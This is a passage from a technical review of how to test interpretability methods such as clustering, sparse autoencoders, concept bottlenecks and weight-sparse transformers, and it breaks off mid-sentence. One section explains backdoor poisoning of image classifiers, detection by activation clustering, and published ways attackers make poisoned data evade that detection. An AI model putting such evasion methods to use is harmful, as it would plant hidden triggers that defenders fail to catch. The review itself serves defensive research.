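### Clustering the inputs and an untrained network

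The obvious controls are to run the same clustering on the raw inputs and on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Clusters that appear equally clearly in either control are not evidence of anything the network learned.

An untrained network is a stronger baseline than one might expect. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) notes that a classifier on top of the last convolutional layer of a random AlexNet reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. The figure comes from Noroozi and Favaro, who froze the random convolutional layers and trained the layers above them. It therefore measures how much class information a trained classifier can get from random features. This shows that the features contain something for a clustering method to find, but not that they form clusters by themselves.

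Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For 100 features per SAE, another language model wrote a description from texts that activated the feature, then used the description to judge which words in new texts would activate it.

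The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version did better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance. An SAE seems to find features that are easy to describe as long as a word has the same vector each time it appears.

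The replies mostly accept the result and dispute what follows from it. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant argues that the random models' features each respond to a single word, such as "tasks", and that a language model can describe and predict such features very easily. Another points out that researchers at Anthropic tried random weights in their first SAE paper in 2023. They too found many single-word features, and could make little sense of the others.

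Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different words, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on word i. A feature that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3, using logarithms to base 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. Only trained models had features that were spread over many words and still easy to describe. The SAEs had therefore found something in the trained models that they didn't find in the random ones, but the usual score couldn't detect it. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result is about the scores and doesn't show that SAEs fail.

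Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the individual dimensions of three language models and repeated the search with random weights. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Random weights | Trained | Share of the above-chance score present without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 36% |
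| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 52% |

Training clearly matters here. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.844 for Mistral would credit training with about twice what it added.

Board games allow a sharper comparison, because the true state of the board is known. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer that read chess moves as text. Rebuilding the board from SAE features scored 0.85 with the trained transformer and 0.01 with a random one. Heap and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to language, where concepts such as "serendipitous" are already rare in the text and so suit a method that looks for rare features.

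The chess study also shows why the inputs need a separate control. The reconstruction scored 0.52 even at the first layer, where the network has computed little about the board, because many pieces were on their starting squares. When Karvonen and colleagues left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

X used untrained transformers and Filan and colleagues used shuffled weights as the same kind of control. Plate was in effect asking for such a control when warning Elman.

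### Random directions in place of learned ones

One can also keep the trained network and randomise parts of the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two language models, keeping some parts of each SAE at or near random values. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, the dictionary is a fixed set of random directions. In a "frozen encoder" SAE, the weights that determine which features respond to a vector are fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

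These results are for one kind of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds. The concept tests measure whether the most relevant feature, or the five most relevant, can be used to identify properties such as a text's topic. In the editing test, changing features should change the model's output to place Paris in Japan without affecting its other answers about Paris.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept test, one feature | Concept test, five features | Editing |
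|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs. They quote baseline scores of 0.69 on the concept test and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on each for the trained SAE. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which loses 13 points on the five-feature test. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-feature test and 20 of 30 on editing.

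Even the weaker conclusion is a problem, because an SAE with entirely random directions gets 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5 on the concept test. With more than 73,000 directions, some will align with a topic by chance. Features of the soft-frozen SAE were also almost as easy to describe as those of the trained one, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90.

The soft-frozen result is hard to interpret because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still learn a lot. It can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions nearly every target is almost perpendicular to a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity with such a target to about 0.31. Editing then scored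 0.681, not far below the trained score of 0.720.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that every baseline still contains trained parts, and that only layer 12 gives evidence about editing, because the editing scores at the other two sites were all near 0.5. It also cites a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the task was to control, with a few edits, how GPT-2 decides who received an object in a sentence such as "John gave a drink to". Random directions did much worse than learned ones, so a demanding causal task can evidently detect differences that the standard benchmarks miss.

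The same control takes almost no computation for k-means, since k randomly chosen activation vectors can serve as the centroids without any optimisation. The 90% fidelity of Kroeger and Bindschaedler's cluster paths would be more informative if it were compared with the fidelity of paths built this way.

### Do the same clusters come back?

A clustering that changes with the random seed can't be a description of the network, which didn't change. Researchers often compare two clusterings with the Rand index, the share of pairs of points that both clusterings treat alike, by putting them together or keeping them apart. With many clusters this is flattering. Two unrelated clusterings into 20 equal groups agree on (1/20)² + (19/20)² = 90.5% of pairs, because most pairs are apart in both. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance:

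(R − E) / (1 − E),

where R is the observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance. An impressive 95% becomes (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47.

Stability is necessary, but it is weak evidence on its own. For example, 10,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 1 contain no groups, yet k-means with k = 2 splits them at 0.5 every time and removes 75% of the total squared distance. Evidence of real groups therefore has to be stronger than what data without groups produces.

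Changing the number of clusters is a harder test. If k = 20 finds "dogs" and k = 40 finds "dogs indoors" and "dogs outdoors", the analyst has two levels of detail. If k = 40 instead mixes dogs with cats on sofas, the two results conflict, which is a problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an encouraging result from a method by Bushnaq and colleagues that divides a network's weights, rather than its activity, into parts. The method always used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 parts, even when the number available ranged from half to four times the usual number. The methods they compared it with, which are relatives of the SAE, used more features whenever their dictionary was larger. A steady count doesn't guarantee that the parts are the same, but a count that grows with the dictionary suggests that the analyst's setting determines the result.

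The clusters can also depend on the choice of distance. Of the vectors (1, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 1), the first is closest to the third by ordinary distance but closest to the second by angle. Neither measure is wrong in general, but ordinary distance can give different clusters for two networks that compute the same function, as the rescaled rectangle showed earlier. A claim that holds under only one distance therefore needs a reason for using that distance.

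Apollo Research note that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on the texts used to train it. Labels can depend just as heavily on the texts used to study a component. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had classed as a "previous-token head", a head that attends to the word just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label presumably fitted the narrow task on which the earlier researchers had studied the head.

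The scores used to compare explanations are unstable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin repeated standard tests on the same SAE with new random seeds. The standard deviation ranged from 0.2% to 23% of the score, depending on the test. One test also gave a wrong ranking that more repetitions would not fix. On artificial data, Chanin built an SAE from 4,096 of the true features with exactly the right strengths, and the test ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs.

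### Interventions

An intervention checks whether the later layers use the difference between clusters. If c₁ and c₂ are the centroids of two clusters, one can take an input from the first, replace its activation vector h with

h + (c₂ − c₁),

and let the network finish. If the output becomes typical of the second cluster, the difference matters. Swapping the entire vector with one from the other cluster is a weaker test. In a network where everything passes through that layer, the output will always follow the swap, whatever the clusters mean.

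In the language-model experiments above, removing an unrelated concept could do far more damage than removing a random direction, so the shift between two other clusters is a better control than random noise.

Interventions often show that the most prominent structure in a network's activity isn't the structure the network uses most. K-means and SAEs both minimise squared distance, so they favour directions in which the activity varies a lot. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which an SAE used 593 features to represent the direction of greatest variation at one point in a model, although changing the activity along that direction had no effect beyond the first word of a text. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two features for the same direction.

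Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the variance in a model's vectors can have little effect on its answers. They split vectors for concepts into a small part, chosen for its effect on the words the model would produce, and a remainder. The small part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Clustering the whole vectors would therefore have grouped them mainly by the remainder. The models are proprietary, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

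One response is to cluster the channels' effects on the output instead of their activity. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the winning class score for 50,000 images. A very active channel contributes nothing if the later layers don't use it. They then decomposed the contributions and the activations with the same kind of SAE. It reconstructed both about equally well, with average R² values of 0.85 and 0.84, but the groups of channels found from contributions gave much better control over the network's output. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen using contributions, largely destroyed the network's ability to recognise black widow spiders and left other classes mostly intact. Contributions have an advantage in this comparison because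 calculating them already uses the class score, which is also the reason for using them.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching, an intervention that overwrites part of a network's activity with values from another input, can have exactly the intended effect for the wrong reason. For example, suppose a network recognises cats without using either of two neurons. The first neuron is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but the next layer ignores it. The second is 0 for every real input, though the next layer would answer "cat" if it were on.

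A dog has activity (−1, 0) and a cat has (1, 0), so their projections on the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 are −1/√2 and 1/√2. Patching the cat's value along this direction into the dog's activity adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second neuron is now on, and the network answers "cat". The diagonal direction separates cats from dogs and controls the answer, even though the network uses neither neuron to tell them apart.

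The patch worked because it put the network in a state that no real input produces. Centroids can do this too. The average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), which may be unlike every member of the cluster. A partial remedy is to check that the altered vector stays within the range of values seen on real inputs, and to test each neuron or direction separately. Either check would have exposed the trick in the example. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by training the model with blanked-out words, so that it has already been trained on missing information. This isn't possible when the network being studied is already frozen.

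Haklay and colleagues propose a different kind of intervention, which tests whether the network components in a group are interchangeable, as they should be if they share a function. This checks the grouping without requiring anyone to judge the group's label.

### Faults with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct clustering for a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data, where it is known. They built each vector of 100 numbers from about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance,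 but three found only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth found 43%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data well while missing almost all the true directions. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were independent of each other.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides a more realistic test, using a small language model built so that its neurons specialise. The model learns from text, and its specialised neurons provide a set of known units. A method that models how a layer turns inputs into outputs recovered these units with 53% higher similarity than an SAE, which only reconstructs the outputs. This fits Apollo Research's argument that activations alone leave out something important.

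Planting a fault tests whether a method would find what users care about. The coloured squares on the cat and dog photographs were an easy test of this kind, and poisoned training data are a harder one. An attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label, so that the network learns to produce that label whenever it sees the mark. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for these images one label at a time. They take the last hidden layer's activation vectors, reduce their dimension and run k-means with k = 2. For example, if the network recognises genuine sevens by their shape and images falsely labelled as sevens by the mark, the two groups should fall into different clusters.

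On handwritten digits, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned images from clean ones, with over 99% of images in the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels worked much less well, so here the groups do come from the network. K-means also splits clean classes in two, so Chen and colleagues checked whether a suspicious cluster was really poisoned. Among other checks, they retrained the network without that cluster and looked at how it classified the removed images, since genuine sevens should still be classified as sevens.

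The method relies on poisoned and clean images having different activations, and an attacker can prevent that. Tan and Shokri (2020), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained the network to make the two kinds of activation indistinguishable. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, needed to control only the data. They added some marked images with correct labels, which weakened the link between the mark and a distinct internal state, and the attack still worked. Finding no suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean.

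Spectral relevance analysis looks for accidental faults by clustering heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. One cluster of heatmaps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the car a horse, which confirmed that it relied on the tag.

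Heatmaps reflect how the network uses an image more closely than activations do, but they show only where the evidence lies. Clustering them could easily miss a shortcut based on a picture's overall tint, which has no specific location. It could just as easily miss a tag whose position varies between images, because the heatmaps wouldn't match pixel by pixel.

### Several explanations for one network

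A clustering that passes all these tests may not be the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched for parts of the network that compute this by themselves, and for logical steps that match the activity of particular neurons, both when the network runs normally and when values are swapped between runs on different inputs.

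Many different parts reproduced the network perfectly, and each part allowed several interpretations of what its neurons compute. A test in the other direction started with two different proposed algorithms for the task. Both matched the network perfectly under every swap, and each matched in more than one place.

An even smaller network makes this less mysterious:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

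y = h₁ − 2h₂, with the answer "yes" if y is above 0.5.

The four possible inputs give the activation vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which form three perfect clusters. These clusters fit two readings of the network. On the first, h₁ detects "at least one", h₂ detects "both", and the network answers yes to the first without the second. Swapping either neuron's value between inputs always gives the answer this reading predicts. For example, putting h₂ = 1 into an input with h₁ = 1 gives y = −1, a "no". On the second reading, the two neurons together hold a count of 0, 1 or 2, and the network answers yes to a count of 1. Swapping both values at once always gives the answer this reading predicts.

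These two readings arguably don't conflict, since "a count of one" and "at least one but not both" are the same fact. Philosophers of science have long accepted that one phenomenon can have several good explanations at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues allow for this by counting explanations as incompatible only if they share the same purpose and kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm or in where it is located in the network. By that standard, their networks still had many incompatible explanations.

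Méloux and colleagues discuss two other replies. The pragmatic one is that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change that behaviour, whether or not the explanation is unique. The other is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The pragmatic reply seems right for someone who wants to remove a shortcut from a classifier. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may make different predictions about those inputs.

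The main reason for caution about the result is that the networks were tiny. A task with four possible inputs rules out very few algorithms. A richer task would rule out more, but a larger network also offers more places to find a match, and experiments on tiny networks can't show which effect is larger. Madsen and colleagues cite the result in support of training networks to be explainable from the start, though a network trained that way would need the same tests.

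### A minimum set of tests

A claim that clusters describe a network should come with at least the following:

1. The same clustering of the raw inputs and of an untrained network, with the difference reported alongside the trained network's own score.
2. The same analysis with random centroids or directions, in the same number.
3. Repeats with other seeds, other values of k, another distance and another dataset, compared with an index that corrects for chance.
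4. Labels tested on new inputs, including inputs that should not belong to the cluster.
5. An intervention on new inputs, with shifts between unrelated clusters as the control, and a check that the altered activity stays within its normal range.
6. A planted fault about as subtle as the ones the method is supposed to find.

Not every claim needs all six. The first four are enough to claim only that a network represents a distinction. Claiming that the network uses the distinction also requires the fifth. Claiming that a network has no hidden shortcut because no cluster revealed one depends almost entirely on the sixth.

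## How do methods that change the model work, and what do they cost?

Changing a model to make it easier to explain can make it less accurate, more expensive to train or dependent on human labels. Measuring these drawbacks requires a control model with the same architecture, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, but without the change. Filan and colleagues had such controls for their small networks, but controls are expensive to train for large models, so the drawbacks reported for large models are much less certain.

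### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from that list alone. Koh and colleagues formalised the design in 2020. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, one part of the network turns the input x into concept scores, c = φ(x), and a second part turns those scores into an answer, y = ψ(c). Training requires both the correct concepts and the correct answer for each example, and penalises errors in either.

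Suppose a bird classifier uses the concepts "black feathers", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", and calculates its score for "cormorant" as

2 · black + 1 · hooked + 3 · webbed − 4.

A photograph with all three concepts scores 2. If a user sees that the feet aren't webbed and changes that concept from 1 to 0, the score drops to −1, which can correct the answer.

The list of concepts can leave out information needed to classify the input. Three yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most eight kinds of bird, and if crows and ravens have the same three values, no choice of ψ can tell them apart. In their survey, Gao and colleagues attribute the accuracy that strict bottlenecks often lose to this missing information. A longer list helps, but somebody has to label every concept on it.

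The concept scores in a bottleneck can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the model gives "black feathers" a score of 0.95 for ravens and 0.85 for crows. Both scores count as a correct yes, but ψ can use the difference between them to identify the species. Training φ and ψ together encourages this, because any extra information that improves the final prediction lowers the loss. A user would then read "black feathers" as the explanation for a distinction that has nothing to do with colour.

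One remedy is to train the two parts separately and give ψ the correct concept labels during training. The error in the final answer then never reaches φ, so training doesn't push φ to encode extra information about the species in its scores. Hybrid bottlenecks instead pass extra information to ψ through a second, unlabeled channel. This can restore accuracy, but the answer may then depend on information outside the named concepts. CB-LLM, a hybrid for language models, therefore trains the second channel to contain as little information about the named concepts as possible. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a number, which can capture shades of meaning but presumably also allows more leakage.

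### Concept layers for a network that is already trained

A post-hoc concept bottleneck takes less work because it keeps the trained layers frozen and replaces only the last step. The developer finds a direction v for each concept in the last hidden layer, for instance with the linear classifiers that TCAV uses, and scores each input by h · v/‖v‖, where h is the input's activation vector in that layer. A new linear classifier then predicts the answer from these scores.

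The new classifier can use only the part of h that lies along the concept directions. For example, if the direction for "striped" is (1, 0), the vectors (4, 1) and (4, 3) both score 4. If the original network used the second number to tell tigers from zebras, a classifier with only this concept can't tell them apart. Adding a correction that reads h directly can recover the lost accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of the answer. Comparing the accuracy of the original network with that of the concept classifier, with and without the correction, shows how much of the accuracy comes from the correction rather than the concepts.

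The replaced final layer in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* is a relative of this approach, with clusters instead of named concepts.

Fine-tuning, or further training, goes further and changes the weights inside the network. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes B-cos language models, which start from a trained model and replace each neuron's weighted sum with

|cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · (ŵ · x),

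where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input x and the weights w, and ŵ is w scaled to length 1. With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half of what ŵ · x alone would give. Training therefore rewards weights that point in the same direction as the useful inputs. For any single input the multipliers are fixed numbers, so these layers reduce to one weighted sum, much as a ReLU network does within a linear region. The hope is that its weights are easier to read.

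### Codebook features build clustering into the network

K-means replaces activation vectors with centroids only in the analyst's records, whereas the codebook features of Tamkin and colleagues make the replacement inside the network. A layer's output becomes a combination of a few vectors from a learned codebook, and later layers receive this combination instead of the original. Training requires no concept labels and minimises the language model's usual loss together with the approximation error.

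Suppose a codebook contains (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), and the layer may use only one of them. The activation vectors (4, 2) and (2, 3) are both nearest to (3, 3), so the next layer receives (3, 3) in both cases and can't respond to the difference between them. Unlike ordinary k-means, the codebook guarantees that later layers can't use differences within a cluster, provided that no other connection carries the original vector past it. Lu and colleagues checked their clusters by substituting averages into a network that was already trained, whereas a network with a codebook trains with the substitution in place, so its weights can adapt to it.

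Choosing one of 1,024 vectors severely restricts the network, because it passes on at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information per word, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits. Choosing eight of the 1,024 raises the limit to about 65 bits. It also lets a word belong to several clusters at once, as a sparse autoencoder does, but here the rest of the network computes with the chosen vectors.

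Swapping one codebook vector for another therefore changes what the later layers compute. But someone still has to name each vector by looking at the inputs for which the network uses it, and the name needs the same tests as any cluster label. Gao and colleagues note that Tamkin and colleagues tested the method only on fairly small language models and a limited set of tasks, so how it behaves at larger scales is an open question.

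### Transformers with almost no connections

Codebooks restrict what passes between layers. Another approach is to restrict the connections themselves, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did at OpenAI. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 isn't zero. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
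2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if four weights after an update are 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 and only two may be nonzero, they become 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero is still updated in the next step, so it can return if its absolute value becomes larger than that of one of the weights that were kept. Training starts with all the weights allowed to be nonzero, and usually lowers that share gradually over the first half. The models also keep only the strongest quarter of the activations at each point.

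The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other component was fixed at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct completion a probability of about 86%.

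The sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and nine connections. An early layer turns the opening quote into two signals. The first is positive for any quote, and the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Near the end of the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote.

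A circuit for nested lists allowed a more demanding test because it predicted an unexpected mistake, and a correct prediction of this kind is much stronger evidence for an explanation than its looking sensible. The model has to decide whether a list ends with one bracket or two. The circuit measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so it should fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

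These are the best cases, however, since Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's work. Their test also holds the activity of unused components at its average, which makes it easier to pass than a test that replaces that activity with values from random inputs. The circuits are not fully faithful under the stricter test.

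### What sparsity costs

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. One common chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but conclude that models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

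If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because there are more possible places for connections. But the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to train a leading language model this way.

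### Can people understand a single weight?

A small circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short description of all the places where a given weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the words whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a small program that identifies such places. One program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

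To score a program, they restored the weight only in the places the program selected as mattering, and then only everywhere else. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.002 with the weight restored in the selected places, which recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else recovers 10%, the program's score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A weight passes if its program scores at least 75% and selects no more than half of the text. The second measurement and the limit on coverage rule out programs that succeed by selecting almost everything.

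The choice of text made a large difference:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of nonzero weights that pass. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strict test, the sparse one scores 9.6% and the other 1.5%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strict test gives.

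Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the programs check only nearby words and can't express conditions such as "inside an open string". But a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes. The rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Drori, who trained the two story models, has raised a different concern about sparse circuits in a post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

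### Bridges from a sparse model to an ordinary one

Since nobody can afford to replace large models with sparse ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense model that already exists. They train the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention layer and each fully connected layer. A bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activation vector into one for the sparse model, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Training adds three penalties to the sparse model's usual loss:

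- The encoder and decoder should each predict the other model's activations accurately.
- If a text passes through the first layers of the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model, the prediction should match the dense model's own.
- The same should hold for a text that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Eight such layers give 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix the two models. Training covers only the mixtures that switch once, so the others remain untested.

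The sparse model is a surrogate that must match the dense model at every layer, not just in its output. The bridges also let researchers use the sparse model to intervene on the dense one. In one trial, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's "type of quote" signal to its value for a single quote and sent the change across a bridge into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the other trial, they changed a signal that marks lines of code ending in a colon, and the dense model's probability of a colon rose less steeply.

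This is promising because the explanation comes from the sparse model, while the prediction that changes is the dense model's. But both trials used the same four-layer dense model, and the researchers picked the signals by hand. Bridging a large model would also require a sparse model of similar ability and the computation to train it. The researchers suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception.

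### Steerling-8B adds up concepts

Madsen and colleagues built concepts into a much larger language model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity and so has a commercial interest in showing that the approach works. Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right.

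Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the layer that scores possible words. It splits the final activation vector h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + uₘUₘ

ε = h − k̂ − û

Each Kᵢ is a learned vector for a known, named concept, and kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present. The Uⱼ are vectors for unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. The model has 33,732 known concepts and about 101,000 unknown ones, but the finished version uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token.

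The next layer scores a word y by multiplying h̄ by a vector W for that word, so the score is exactly

k̂ · W + û · W + ε · W.

Suppose h = (3, 2) and W = (1, 2). The concept "sports" has strength 0.5 and vector (4, 0), so it contributes (2, 0) to h̄. An unknown concept contributes (0, 1), which leaves a residual of (1, 1). The three parts add 2, 2 and 3 to the word's score, for a total of 7. Setting "sports" to zero and keeping the residual lowers the score to 5, as the breakdown predicts.

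However, exactness alone means little, because the residual makes the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are. If we replace the vector for "sports" with an arbitrary one, (−2, 6), it contributes (−1, 3) to h̄ and 5 to the score. The residual becomes (4, −2) and contributes 0, and the total is still 7. The quality of the breakdown therefore depends on how well training gives the concepts their meaning.

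The same example shows a weakness in the company's measure of how much the concepts explain. The measure adds the absolute contributions of known and unknown concepts and divides by the total including the residual. It gives (2 + 2)/7 = 57% for the sensible vector and (5 + 2)/7 = 100% for the arbitrary one. Steerling-8B's score of 88% before instruction training also includes the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on named concepts.

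The module also shows only which concepts the model's final vector contains. The transformer layers that produce this vector are as hard to follow as in other models. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

### Training the concepts

Labelling was a large task in itself. Guide Labs built a system that extracted candidate concepts from millions of documents, and then ran a separate labelling model over about 11 billion passages. The labels apply to whole passages, so training combines the strengths at individual tokens into the probability that a concept appears at least once:

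1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are now the strengths of one concept at successive masked tokens. Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.64.

In a test with 100 of the concepts, people saw only words that are unusually common in each concept's passages. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. They also rated the system's names higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5), so the names are evidently good when the concepts are coherent.

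To limit leakage, training replaces the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones at every step at first, then about half the time, and not at all by the end of a second training stage. From then on, nothing in this schedule stops the model from using a concept's strength to carry other information. After instruction training, a measure of the overlap between known and unknown concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 (lower is better).

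Steering a model towards a concept did not always change its text either. Madsen and colleagues steered by adding a concept's vector to the model's activity. After the first stage of training, this often failed for less common concepts, and roughly a third had no effect at any strength. They attribute this to the fact that such additions had not been part of the model's training, so they added short training phases for steering. A combined score for relevance and fluency rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before the extra training.

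### What did the concept module cost?

The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Its share falls as models grow because the list of concepts stays the same, from 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer to a projected 1% or less at the size of leading models.

For the effect on ability, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module and fitted curves of the form

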